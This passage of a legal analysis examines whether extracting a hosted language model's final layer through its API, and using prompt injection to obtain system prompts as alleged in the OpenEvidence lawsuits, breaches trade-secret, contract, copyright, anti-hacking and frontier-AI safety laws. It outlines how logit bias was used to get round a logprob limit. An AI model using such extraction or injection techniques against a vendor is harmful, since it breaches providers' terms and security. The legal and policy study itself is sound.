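Many vendors' terms of use prohibit reverse engineering. A customer who agrees to such a term and then extracts the weights has probably breached a contract, if the term is enforceable. The customer may also have misappropriated a trade secret, which would matter because trade-secret law allows larger damages and claims against people who never agreed to the terms. The Beck Reed Riden article calls whether this is misappropriation an open question and says no published decision is directly on point.

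Some legal authority supports the view that the breach makes the method improper. In *K & G Oil Tool v. G & G Fishing Tool* (1958), a company rented a rival's magnetic tool for retrieving objects from oil wells and agreed not to take it apart, but did so and made its own version. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the judgment against it. Like a customer of a hosted model, the company had paid to use the tool but did not own it. Texas has since written a similar rule into its trade-secret statute, which treats reverse engineering as proper "unless prohibited". Hrdy notes that some courts have gone further and held that knowingly violating terms of use to get information is improper by definition.

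California takes the opposite approach. Under its statute, reverse engineering "alone" is not improper means. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a software company alleged that a competitor had accepted a licence that banned reverse engineering, then reverse engineered a trial copy to make a rival product. The federal court held that breaching the licence did not turn reverse engineering into improper means.

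Justice Moreno of the California Supreme Court had made a similar point in 2003, when that court heard the DVD encryption case. He wrote that no authority let a company use a consumer form contract to redefine reverse engineering as improper, so that it could sue even people who had not agreed to the contract.

The federal wording can support either side. A vendor could argue that the phrase "any other lawful means" limits the exemption to lawful reverse engineering, and that reverse engineering in breach of a contract is not lawful. A customer could answer that the word "other" shows that Congress already considered reverse engineering lawful. The federal list of improper means also includes breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy". A promise not to analyse a product is a different duty, because someone can break it without telling anyone what they found. But the Texas statute expressly includes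 breach of a duty "to prohibit discovery" of a secret.

The vendor might also argue that a customer who clicks "I agree" while planning to extract the weights has made a misrepresentation. If a court accepted this, most deliberate breaches would become misappropriation, and the vendor would have to prove what the customer intended when agreeing to the terms.

The customer seems to have the better argument under the federal statute, and the policy reasoning in *Fanberg* also favors the customer. The Ninth Circuit refused to impose a duty of secrecy on every lock owner because such a duty would have given the company patent-like protection. A standard form contract that every API customer has to accept has nearly the same effect as that duty. But the court was rejecting an implied duty, and contracts normally bind the people who make them. The reasoning therefore protects customers more from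 trade-secret claims than from contract claims.

Even if the calculation is proper, the vendor may have another claim. Under section 1839(5), using a secret is misappropriation if the user learned it in circumstances that created a duty to "limit the use of the trade secret". A vendor could argue that a ban on using its service to build competing models creates such a duty. But such a ban usually covers the service's outputs and doesn't mention weights, and Hrdy's doubts about confidentiality duties in standard-form terms apply here too.

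| Law | Treatment of reverse engineering | Likely effect of a valid contractual ban |
|---|---|---|
| Federal | Not improper means | Unsettled |
| California | Not improper means "alone" | Breach of contract only, under *Aqua Connect* |
| Texas | Proper "unless prohibited" | Can make it improper |
| EU Directive | Lawful in two situations | Depends on which situation applies |

### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

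OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Pathway Medical could have tested some of these arguments, although it was about a system prompt, not weights. In its complaint of 26 February 2025, OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, inputs designed to make a model ignore its instructions. OpenEvidence's terms of use prohibited reverse engineering. Hrdy expected the trade-secret claim to look very strong at first, because Pathway had allegedly impersonated a medical professional and clearly violated the terms.

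Pathway gave a different account in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It described a single 15-minute chat in November 2024, in which the chatbot answered the questions at issue with variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence." Pathway admitted that its chief medical officer, a Canadian doctor, had no US provider number, but said he had registered under his real name and email address. Pathway also said that OpenEvidence's own staff had used invalid provider numbers to test Pathway's product.

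JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm* describes Pathway's motion as a defence of prompt injection as lawful reverse engineering. But in the trade-secret part of the motion, Pathway argued instead that OpenEvidence had not identified what was secret about its prompt, and had alleged only attempts to obtain it, which the civil statute does not cover. Neither argument would help a customer who had recovered a model's last layer, because the vendor could describe the secret precisely and compare it with the customer's matrix.

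OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint in August 2025 and dropped the case on 23 October, but kept the right to sue again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025), it planned to pursue the same allegations in its separate case against Pathway's new owner, Doximity. It had also sued Veracity Health, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the two companies settled at the end of October.

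That left the Doximity case, also in Massachusetts, in which OpenEvidence again alleges that a competitor posed as a medical professional and used prompt injection. In September 2025, Doximity asked the judge to dismiss the case. In November, Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) listed a new accusation by two rivals that OpenEvidence was using the courts to harass competitors.

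A ruling for OpenEvidence would not necessarily make parameter recovery improper. Prompt injection is used to extract text that a model's owner has told it to withhold, often by giving the model false information, whereas the 2024 parameter-recovery attacks used only settings that the API offered. The court could also rule for OpenEvidence on the narrower ground of the alleged false credentials.

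Another AI trade-secret dispute produced rulings in 2026, but they concerned recruitment rather than reverse engineering. xAI had accused OpenAI of encouraging new employees to bring xAI's secrets with them. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case for a second time in June because asking recruits about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

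### The European rule

Article 3 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive deals with possession more directly than US law does. It allows people to acquire a secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product or object if it is available to the public, or if they possess it lawfully and have no legally valid duty to limit acquisition of the secret.

An API customer never possesses the model, so they would argue that it has been made available to the public. The vendor could reply that it has made only a service available, and that a service is not a "product or object". The customer could reasonably answer that the article lists observation and testing separately from disassembly, and that people can observe or test a thing without possessing it. A court could still read the wording as the vendor does.

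If public availability is enough, a ban in the vendor's terms may not matter. Germany's version of the rule lists public availability and lawful possession separately, and mentions a contractual duty only for possession. But a recital in the Directive's introduction says that reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product should be lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed". A court can use a recital to interpret an article but not to override it.

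The vendor could also object to how a customer later uses the parameters. Article 4 makes it unlawful to use a trade secret in breach of a contractual duty to limit its use, so a customer who acquired the last layer lawfully could still be liable for using it in a competing product. The Directive also treats conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices" as unlawful, which gives a court some room to consider deception or the evasion of limits.

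A European who queries an American model may be subject to both European and U.S. law. Under section 1837 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the federal rules apply to conduct abroad if "an act in furtherance of the offense" took place in the United States. A vendor would argue that sending millions of queries to U.S. servers is such an act.

### Criminal liability

The federal trade-secret theft statute, 18 U.S.C. 1832, has no express exception for reverse engineering. It covers anyone who steals a secret, obtains it by fraud or deception, or copies, duplicates or replicates it without authorization. A person can be imprisoned for up to ten years, and an organisation can be fined up to $5 million or three times the value of the secret, whichever is greater.

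The 2016 definition of improper means applies to the whole chapter, including section 1832, but it doesn't directly limit that section because the term doesn't appear there. A prosecutor could therefore argue that someone who calculates a model's weights in breach of the vendor's terms has replicated them "without authorization", even if the vendor would lose a civil case.

That result would be surprising, and there are good arguments against it. An explanatory statement in the Senate record from 1996, when Congress created the crime, says that replicating a secret after gaining lawful access to it "should be fine" if doing so breaks no other rule. This is slightly circular, because the new law is one of the rules it mentions. But courts normally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and Congress has since said in the same chapter that reverse engineering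 is not an improper way to learn a secret.

The prosecutor would also have to prove, as a vendor in a civil case would not, that the defendant intended to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A rival company that recovers weights for its own product might meet that test, but researchers who measure a hidden dimension, report the flaw and delete their data almost certainly would not.

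Criminal law covers failed attempts more broadly than civil law. Pathway argued that trying and failing to obtain a system prompt was not misappropriation, but section 1832 also punishes attempts and conspiracies. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the Third Circuit held that a defendant can be guilty of attempting to steal a trade secret if they believed the information was secret, even if it was not. The low price of recovering ada's last layer might therefore defeat a vendor's civil claim without protecting someone who bribed an employee for a copy they believed was secret.

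## Contract, copyright and computer-access law

OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Doximity has turned from a trade-secret case into a contract case. Steptoe, a US law firm, reports in a 2026 analysis that the defendants said any member of the public could have asked the chatbot for its system prompt. OpenEvidence then filed an amended complaint that dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims but kept its claim for breach of contract, which survived another motion to dismiss. OpenEvidence also sued Veracity Health for breach of contract, false advertising and unfair competition, alleging that Veracity had used more than 600 carefully chosen questions to build a model that mimicked OpenEvidence's. Steptoe suggests that OpenEvidence made no trade-secret claim in that suit because anyone can observe a model's answers.

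If a customer recovers a vendor's model parameters, the vendor might also need claims under contract, copyright or computer-access law, because its trade-secret claim could fail for the reasons given in the last two sections.

### What the terms forbid

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each forbid recovery and imitation in separate clauses. The wording below comes from the Services Agreement that OpenAI issued in May 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Customers may not:

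| Vendor | Discovering components | Building competing models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Reverse Engineer any aspect of the Services" | "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" |
| Google | "reverse engineer, extract or replicate any component of the Services" | "use the Services to develop models that compete with the Services" |
| Anthropic | "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" | "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" |

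OpenAI defines reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks", and Google gives "parameter weights" as an example of what customers may not extract. Anthropic doesn't mention models in its reverse-engineering clause, but calculating a layer from a model's answers is reverse engineering in the ordinary sense.

These bans are older than the published attacks on language models. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) prohibited model extraction in August 2023, three months before Carlini and colleagues had a working demonstration. The version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* in force in February 2024 banned attempts to "extract or replicate the underlying models". A customer who had measured only the hidden dimension could have argued that one number is not a model. Google's present ban on extracting "any component" makes that argument harder, though a hidden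 dimension is strictly a measurement of a component rather than a component itself.

OpenAI's ban on reverse engineering applies regardless of the customer's purpose, so it covers rivals, academics, and businesses that check for unannounced updates using the method Finlayson and colleagues recommend. Its ban on imitation applies only to models that compete with OpenAI. Even then, customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models on the outputs, or train a classifier that they don't distribute or sell. A restaurant chain could therefore train its own review sorter on GPT's answers, but would breach the agreement by extracting GPT's last layer, even out of curiosity.

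The clauses also overlap. Computer scientists often use "model extraction" to mean training a copy on a model's answers, and words like "replicate" and "duplicate" could cover this too. A vendor could therefore accuse someone who distils a competing model of breaching both clauses, whereas someone who recovers a layer and builds nothing with it breaches only the first.

### Whether courts would enforce them

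A vendor should have little trouble showing that an API customer agreed to its terms, because the customer needs an account. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) describes the US requirements as minimal. Most courts ask only for reasonable notice of the terms and a conspicuous link. The harder question is whether the law allows a vendor to impose these particular terms.

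*Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003) is the leading decision enforcing a contractual ban on reverse engineering. Harold Bowers sold an add-on for computer-aided design software under a shrink-wrap licence, a standard form that comes with the package, which prohibited reverse engineering. Baystate studied a copy and released a competing product. A jury awarded Bowers about $3.8 million for breach of contract, and the Federal Circuit upheld the award. The court accepted that copyright law might permit reverse engineering as fair use, but held that people can give up that freedom by contract.

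Judge Dyk dissented on this point. He reasoned that a state could not pass a law abolishing fair use, so it should not enforce a printed form that abolishes it for every buyer. He would have treated a negotiated contract differently. API terms are much closer to Bowers's printed form, but the majority's view is the precedent. The Eighth Circuit reached a similar result in 2005 in a case about online games.

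The main objection to such clauses is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. The Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Henderson and Lemley explain that the circuits disagree about when a contract creates such a right:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract doesn't, because it binds only those who agree to it. Many courts follow this decision.
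- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim over copied song lyrics. Genius had transcribed the lyrics but didn't own them, and was trying to control copying through its terms of use.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California threw out X's contract claims over the copying of public posts. He thought that X was using mass-market terms to build a "private copyright system" of its own.

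Henderson and Lemley conclude that bans on competing models are the terms most likely to fail. These bans restrict what customers do with outputs in which the vendor probably has no copyright, which is close to what Genius and X attempted. They also face objections under competition law, since courts are more suspicious of a company that sells only to customers who promise not to compete than of one that refuses to sell. California law governs most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts outside Europe. The state has a statute against contracts that restrain trade, but its courts allow such restraints between businesses if they are reasonable.

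The ban on recovering components seems more likely to survive. It forbids a way of studying the service but doesn't give the vendor control over copies of its answers, so it looks less like a private copyright. It also leaves customers free to compete by other means. Henderson and Lemley suggest that recovering a layer's exact values is closer to traditional reverse engineering than training on outputs is. That similarity helps the customer under trade-secret law, but it also places the recovery clearly within a contract clause that would be enforceable under *Bowers*.

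Henderson and Lemley would prefer courts not to enforce such bans. They point out that trade-secret law expressly allows reverse engineering, and they see a strong policy argument against letting internet terms override that rule. They say courts are split on the question. Hrdy doubts that standard terms can create a duty of confidentiality, but does not suggest that OpenEvidence's terms are unenforceable as a contract.

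### What a breach would cost

Winning a contract claim might be worth little to the vendor. Contract damages normally compensate for a loss, and a customer who measures a hidden dimension and tells nobody causes little loss. A rival that uses a recovered layer to make distillation cheaper might cause a large loss, but the vendor would have to prove how many sales it lost as a result.

The vendors' own terms also limit the damages they can recover. Anthropic's commercial terms exclude lost profits and cap either side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer managed to extract a layer from Claude for $2,000 and bought nothing else that year, Anthropic could claim at most $2,000 for the breach. The cap also applies to torts, but it probably wouldn't limit a claim for deliberate theft of a trade secret, because the California Supreme Court held in 2025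 that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury, although it can cap them for a mere breach of contract.

OpenAI's agreement gives it more scope to recover damages. It also has a 12-month cap, but the cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the agreement allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions on use. A vendor could reasonably describe a deliberate extraction as wilful. The version dated 1 January 2026 still has a 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), which tracks changes to the agreement.

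An injunction would often be more useful than damages. Both companies send most disputes to private arbitrators but can still seek court orders, such as injunctions, to stop misuse. They can also suspend an account without going to court, which ends the queries at once, but the customer keeps any numbers already recovered. Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025 that model creators had suspended some accounts but had never sued for money or an injunction over their terms. OpenEvidence's lawsuits have changed that, at least for a company that sells a specialised chatbot.

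A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer publishes a recovered matrix, a third party who downloads it has not breached the customer's contract with the vendor. Anthropic forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt at reverse engineering, but that clause also binds only the customer.

### The limits in European software law

*SAS Institute v. World Programming* shows how much the outcome can depend on where a case is heard. World Programming, a British company, bought licences for a learning edition of SAS's statistical software, studied how it behaved, and, without seeing the source code, wrote its own program that could run customers' existing SAS scripts.

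In SAS Institute v World Programming (2012), the EU Court of Justice ruled that copyright doesn't protect a program's functionality or the programming language its users write in. It added that a licensed user may observe, study and test a program to work out the ideas and principles behind it, and that a contract can't take this right away. SAS also sued World Programming in the United States over the same conduct. In 2017, the Fourth Circuit upheld a finding that World Programming had breached the licence's ban on reverse engineering. It also upheld an award of about $79 million, which reflected damages tripled for unfair and deceptive practices.

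European law helped World Programming more than it would help someone who recovers parameters through an API. The Software Directive gives the right to study a program to a person who has "a right to use a copy", and an API customer has no copy. A court might also decide that weights are data rather than a computer program. The right to study is more useful to someone who extracts a model from a phone or car they own.

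Even then, the customer would have to show that recovering weights counts as observation. The Directive is stricter about decompilation, which reconstructs a program's code, and permits it only to make other programs work with the original. A vendor could argue that calculating a model's weights is closer to decompilation than to what World Programming did, which was to imitate a program's behaviour. The customer could reply that decompilation involves copying and translating code, whereas the 2024 attack only runs the model and observes its answers. The Directive's wording seems to support the customer.

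OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover consumers, prohibit attempts to discover "underlying components" except where the law prohibits that restriction. OpenAI's business agreement has a similar exception. Anthropic includes such an exception in its consumer terms but not in its commercial terms. The omission should make little difference, because a contract can't override a mandatory right even if it doesn't mention that right.

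### Copyright in the weights

Copyright law treats imitation more leniently than contract law does. US copyright doesn't cover a "method of operation" or other functional aspects of a work, so a company that trains a model to behave like GPT doesn't copy anything protected when it reproduces that behaviour. The company does copy GPT's answers while collecting training data, but OpenAI probably has no copyright in them. The US Copyright Office won't register material that a machine produced without human creative control, and OpenAI's agreement assigns any rights it may have in the answers to the customer.

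Recovery could infringe copyright only if the weights are a protected work. Henderson and Lemley think they usually aren't, mainly because a training program, not a person, sets each value. The Copyright Office compares writing a prompt to instructing a commissioned artist, who decides how to carry out the instructions. Henderson and Lemley argue that engineers, working through the training data and method, control each weight at least as indirectly as a prompter controls the output. In 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that US copyright requires a human author.

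Courts have protected object code, the ones and zeros of a finished program, since the 1980s, even though people can't easily read it. A vendor might compare its model's weights to object code, but a compiler produces object code by translating instructions that a programmer wrote, and weights have no human-written original. *Shadow Derivatives*, an essay published by the Texas Law Review in 2026, likewise describes weights as "neither expressive works nor discrete inventions".

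The vendor could instead claim human authorship in the selection of the training data, since copyright can protect a creative selection. Henderson and Lemley answer that developers mostly use automated filters on material that other people wrote, and that a model's weights don't reproduce the selection. A vendor could also deliberately make its model memorise text that it owns, then claim that the weights contain a copy. Henderson and Lemley doubt that an AI company would say this in court, because authors who are suing AI companies make the same argument. A Munich court accepted a version of that argument in November 2025, holding that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. Any copyright in those copies belongs to the lyricists, so the ruling doesn't give OpenAI rights in its weights.

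The EU also gives people who invest in databases a separate right that doesn't require creativity. It covers collections of independent items that users can look up individually. A single entry in a weight matrix means nothing without the others, so weights fit this definition badly. The EU Court of Justice has also held that the investment must go into obtaining existing data rather than creating it, and training creates the weights.

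### Whether W · G would be a copy

If a court nevertheless decided that OpenAI has copyright in ada's last layer, it would be no defence to have calculated the layer from the API's outputs. Similarly, someone who rebuilt a novel from an index listing every word and its position would have copied the novel, even if they had never opened it.

The attacker, however, gets *W* · *G*, not *W*. In the four-token model from earlier sections, the row (1, 1) of *W* becomes (3, 4) in the attacker's matrix, so the two matrices look little alike. The vendor would argue that *W* · *G* is a translation of *W*. A translation of a novel can infringe even if it shares no words with the original, because it keeps the plot, the characters and the order of events.

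The attacker's matrix, *W* · *G*, preserves only a set of relations from the original, such as the third row being the sum of the first two. These relations determine which logits the model can produce, so they are part of how it works. *W* · *G* is probably not an infringing copy, because it does not reproduce the original's exact numbers, and protecting the relations would mean protecting function, which the statute excludes.

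In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues recovered the stored weights of logistic regression models themselves. Copyright's merger doctrine would help an attacker who did this. Under that doctrine, courts refuse to protect an expression when it is the only way to express an idea, because protecting it would also protect the idea. Only one set of weights produces a given two-label logistic regression's probabilities, so protecting the weights would also protect the function they compute.

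A language model's last layer has infinitely many equivalents, and which one the vendor stores depends largely on the random numbers used to start training. The vendor could point out that it stores one particular version, but that would be a good argument only if somebody had chosen that version.

### Limits on an API as access controls

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. A person can violate it without copying anything. Hrdy reports that OpenEvidence's original complaint against Pathway included a section 1201 claim and a claim for unauthorised access to a computer. The case ended before a judge ruled on either.

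Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bars circumventing measures that control access to copyrighted works, doesn't fit parameter recovery well. If the weights aren't copyrighted, a measure that hides them doesn't control access to a protected work. The software that runs a model probably is copyrighted, and a login page may control access to it. But a paying customer logs in normally, and the attack in "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) reveals nothing about the software's code.

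The limit on logprobs is the measure that the vendor could most plausibly say was circumvented. OpenAI's API returned only the top five, and the attackers used logit bias to read the rest. They got around the limit in the ordinary sense, but it controlled access to numbers that the model had calculated, not to a work that somebody had written, and they used an option that OpenAI itself provided. Someone who steals a login or breaks encryption to reach the vendor's software would be in a much weaker position. Imitation raises the same questions with the same answers, since it uses the same API and usually needs more ordinary queries.

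Every three years the Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. In October 2024 it refused one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. It recognised that the research was important, but found that the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control over their own platforms, such as account suspensions, and not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have removed them. This reasoning is mildly reassuring to someone who fears a circumvention claim, but it doesn't change their obligations under the provider's contract.

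An existing exemption for good-faith security research would add little protection. It covers research on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on someone else's computer with the permission of its owner or operator. A hosted model runs on the vendor's computers, so a researcher can't rely on the exemption without the vendor's permission.

### A paying customer under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

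The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. The Supreme Court interpreted what it means to exceed authorised access in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, though his department allowed him to use it only for police work. The Court held 6–3 that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to look up licence plates and his motive didn't matter. It described the test as whether the gates to a part of the computer are up or down, meaning whether the person is entitled to access that part at all.

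A customer with an API key is authorized to use the query interface, so the "gates" are up under the test in Van Buren v. United States. The customer may send prompts, set a logit bias and read the logprobs. Doing this to extract a layer of the model uses permitted access for a forbidden purpose, as Van Buren did when he searched a police database. According to Hrdy, the Court indicated that breaching a contract does not necessarily violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

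A vendor might try to distinguish *Van Buren* by arguing that customers have no access to the part of the computer that holds the weights. The statute defines exceeding authorised access as using permitted access to obtain information "in the computer" that the person is not entitled to obtain. The police sergeant in that case saw only records he was allowed to see, whereas the extractor obtains a version of the weights. This is one of the few arguments in these areas of law that would prohibit recovering a model's parameters but not imitating the model, because an imitator obtains only answers.

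The argument is still weak, because the customer never enters the closed area. The vendor's computer sends logprobs through an interface the customer is allowed to use, and the customer calculates the matrix on its own computer. For a language model, the vendor's computer doesn't contain that matrix, since it stores *W* and the customer has *W* · *G*. The majority in *Van Buren* also worried about criminalizing a "breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity."

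The Court left open whether a contract can make access unauthorized or whether only a technical barrier can. Anthropic's terms say that customers may not "access the Services" to build a competing product. A lawyer might argue that this limits access rather than use. But the majority objected to a reading of the statute that would make guilt depend on how an employer phrased its policy, so the wording of Anthropic's terms is unlikely to decide a case.

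Customers take a much greater risk if they keep using an API after the vendor has revoked their access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. Someone who opens a new account under another name after a ban would be in a similar position, whether they are recovering weights or collecting answers to train a copy. A vendor suing under the Act usually also has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of investigating the incident.

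EU law leads to much the same result. The 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access that infringes a security measure. According to one of its recitals, breaking terms of service should not by itself lead to criminal liability.

### Researchers who act without permission

The researchers who extracted layers from ada and babbage had OpenAI's consent, so they faced none of these claims. A researcher who does the same without permission probably breaches the contract but has a good defence under copyright and computer-access law. Whether they would be liable under trade-secret law is uncertain, as discussed in the last two sections. The most likely consequence is a suspended account, which the provider can impose without going to court. A suspension can be serious for someone whose work depends on access to commercial models.

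Finlayson and colleagues took something like this risk in February 2024, when they measured gpt-3.5-turbo without an agreement. No lawsuit over it has been reported. A vendor that sued academics over a harmless measurement would gain little money and attract bad publicity. But researchers can't be sure in advance that a vendor won't sue, and Henderson and Lemley give the chilling of good-faith research as one reason not to enforce such terms. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, discuss voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. Such penalties would address terms that discourage people even though no court would uphold them.

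Bug bounties give researchers some legal protection. Google's terms forbid customers to extract a model's weights, but its bounty programme has offered to pay people who do so. A researcher who follows the programme's rules could argue that Google has given permission. The argument is weaker for work that earns no reward, which may include recovering a single layer or a model's hidden dimension.

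Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. To qualify, a researcher must be testing for or fixing a security flaw, try to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to improve security. Carlini and colleagues would have met this standard even without OpenAI's consent, given how they disclosed the flaw. A company that measures a rival's hidden dimension to estimate the rival's costs would not meet it. The policy doesn't bind vendors or state prosecutors, and it doesn't cover the federal crime of trade-secret theft.

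Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a broader solution in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, which came out a few days before the two papers on extraction. AI companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research that followed the usual rules for disclosing flaws. Because a company might abuse its power to decide who counts as a researcher, independent reviewers could vet applicants or hear appeals.

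The proposal deals mainly with tests of whether a model behaves dangerously, and parameter recovery fits it less well. A harmful answer is usually a single example that the vendor can fix, but a recovered layer is something the vendor owns or wants to own, and rivals can still use it after the vendor closes the leak. A safe harbour that covered recovery would need rules about the recovered parameters themselves. The 2024 study suggests extracting no more than the test requires, not publishing the weights, and deleting them once the vendor has checked the result.

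Legislatures could protect researchers without relying on the vendor's promise. Belgium has done this for security research in general since 2023. Its law protects people who probe a system without permission if they do no more than necessary, report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and don't publish without the centre's agreement. To be protected by a similar rule, Finlayson and colleagues would have had to report the leak to OpenAI and wait for official approval before publishing their estimate.

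## Laws and rules that name model weights

None of the statutes in the last three sections mentions model weights, so their effect on parameter recovery depends on general terms such as "secret" and "access". Since 2025, legislators and officials have written rules that refer to weights or "model extraction" by name. Most of these rules aim to prevent catastrophes or to stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and their drafters probably weren't thinking of someone recovering parameters by solving equations.

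To test the rules, suppose an outsider with an ordinary paid account calculates the last layer of a current frontier model from its answers and posts the matrix, *W* · *G*, online. Nobody is known to have done this, and the matrix would be only a small part of the model.

### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53*, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter in a frontier model" that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The law therefore might not cover one of the best models on the market if its developer trained it efficiently.

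If the target model is above the threshold, every entry in its output projection matrix *W* is a model weight. The hidden dimension isn't one, because training doesn't adjust it. The entries of *W* · *G* are harder to classify, because the vendor's model doesn't contain those numbers.

The definition matters in two places. The first is the list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The list includes unauthorised access to, or modification or exfiltration of, a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

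The outsider probably did not access or exfiltrate anything, since exfiltration normally means copying data out of a system and the outsider never reached the stored weights. The vendor could argue that the weights leaked gradually through the logprobs, but the injury requirement would still not be met, because publishing the last layer doesn't hurt anyone.

That requirement also excludes much worse events. If a developer knew that a burglar had copied a model's complete weights, it still wouldn't have to report the theft to the state as a weights incident until someone was injured, which might not happen for months.

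The statute's other mention of model weights is in its requirements for the safety framework that developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow. The framework must describe how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The statute doesn't define "unreleased", which could refer to models that aren't yet on sale or to any weights the developer hasn't given out. The second reading seems better, because the statute uses a different word, "deploy", for making a model available to customers. On that reading, the last layer of a model behind an API is unreleased, and a developer that knows of a leak ought to address it in its framework.

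The statute doesn't prescribe any particular safeguard, so a framework that covered only hackers and disloyal employees might comply. But a developer that promised to prevent extraction through its API would have to keep that promise.

All these duties fall on the developer, so the outsider breaks no rule in SB 53 by calculating the layer or posting it. The statute doesn't mention distillation, and its provisions on weights don't cover it, because someone who distills a model never obtains the original weights. The yearly review that SB 53 requires is unlikely to change this, since the state's technology department has to reconsider the definition of a frontier model but not that of a weight.

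### New York and Illinois

New York's rule was broader at first. According to the National Law Review, the RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, covered theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release and unauthorised access involving model weights. An incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm, but it did not have to hurt anyone.

Trade-secret law also uses the term "misappropriation", so a vendor that considered the extraction improper would have had some reason to report it under that version. It could still have decided not to, because a layer that can't run on its own is weak evidence of increased risk to the public.

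The legislature then amended the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that an incident involving weights now counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, as in California. Developers will have 72 hours to report such an incident.

The Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly has the same wording on weights as California's statute, including the injury requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law's definitions closely track those of the other two states. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general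 within 72 hours, or 24 in urgent cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

Neither the published layer nor a distilled copy would therefore be a reportable weights incident in any of the three states. Illinois also requires independent audits, and an auditor might ask what a developer has done about a known leak. That would put some pressure on the developer but wouldn't affect the outsider.

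### The EU code of practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its security chapter (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) commits signatories to protecting their models against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The protection must keep the resulting systemic risks acceptable and last until the model's parameters are public or deleted.

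The code is more specific about employees. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that signatories must run background checks on staff and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to unreleased parameters. Signatories must also isolate models to make it harder for them to copy themselves elsewhere. Neither measure would stop a customer from recovering parameters through an API, because that doesn't require access to the parameter files.

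"Unauthorised release" fits the published layer better than any wording in the state laws, because it describes the result and not the method. The vendor didn't agree to the release, and the term applies whether the outsider broke in or calculated the layer from the API's outputs. But signatories to the code only have to keep systemic risk acceptable, and releasing one layer of a closed model adds very little to that risk. A signatory could probably leave the API unchanged without breaching the code. If someone later found a way to use the last layer to recover the layers below it, the signatory would have to reassess the risk.

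The code exempts a model if it is less capable than a model whose parameters anyone can download. A current frontier model would probably not be exempt, but ada and babbage would. The code would therefore not protect the layers that Carlini and colleagues recovered from them in 2024.

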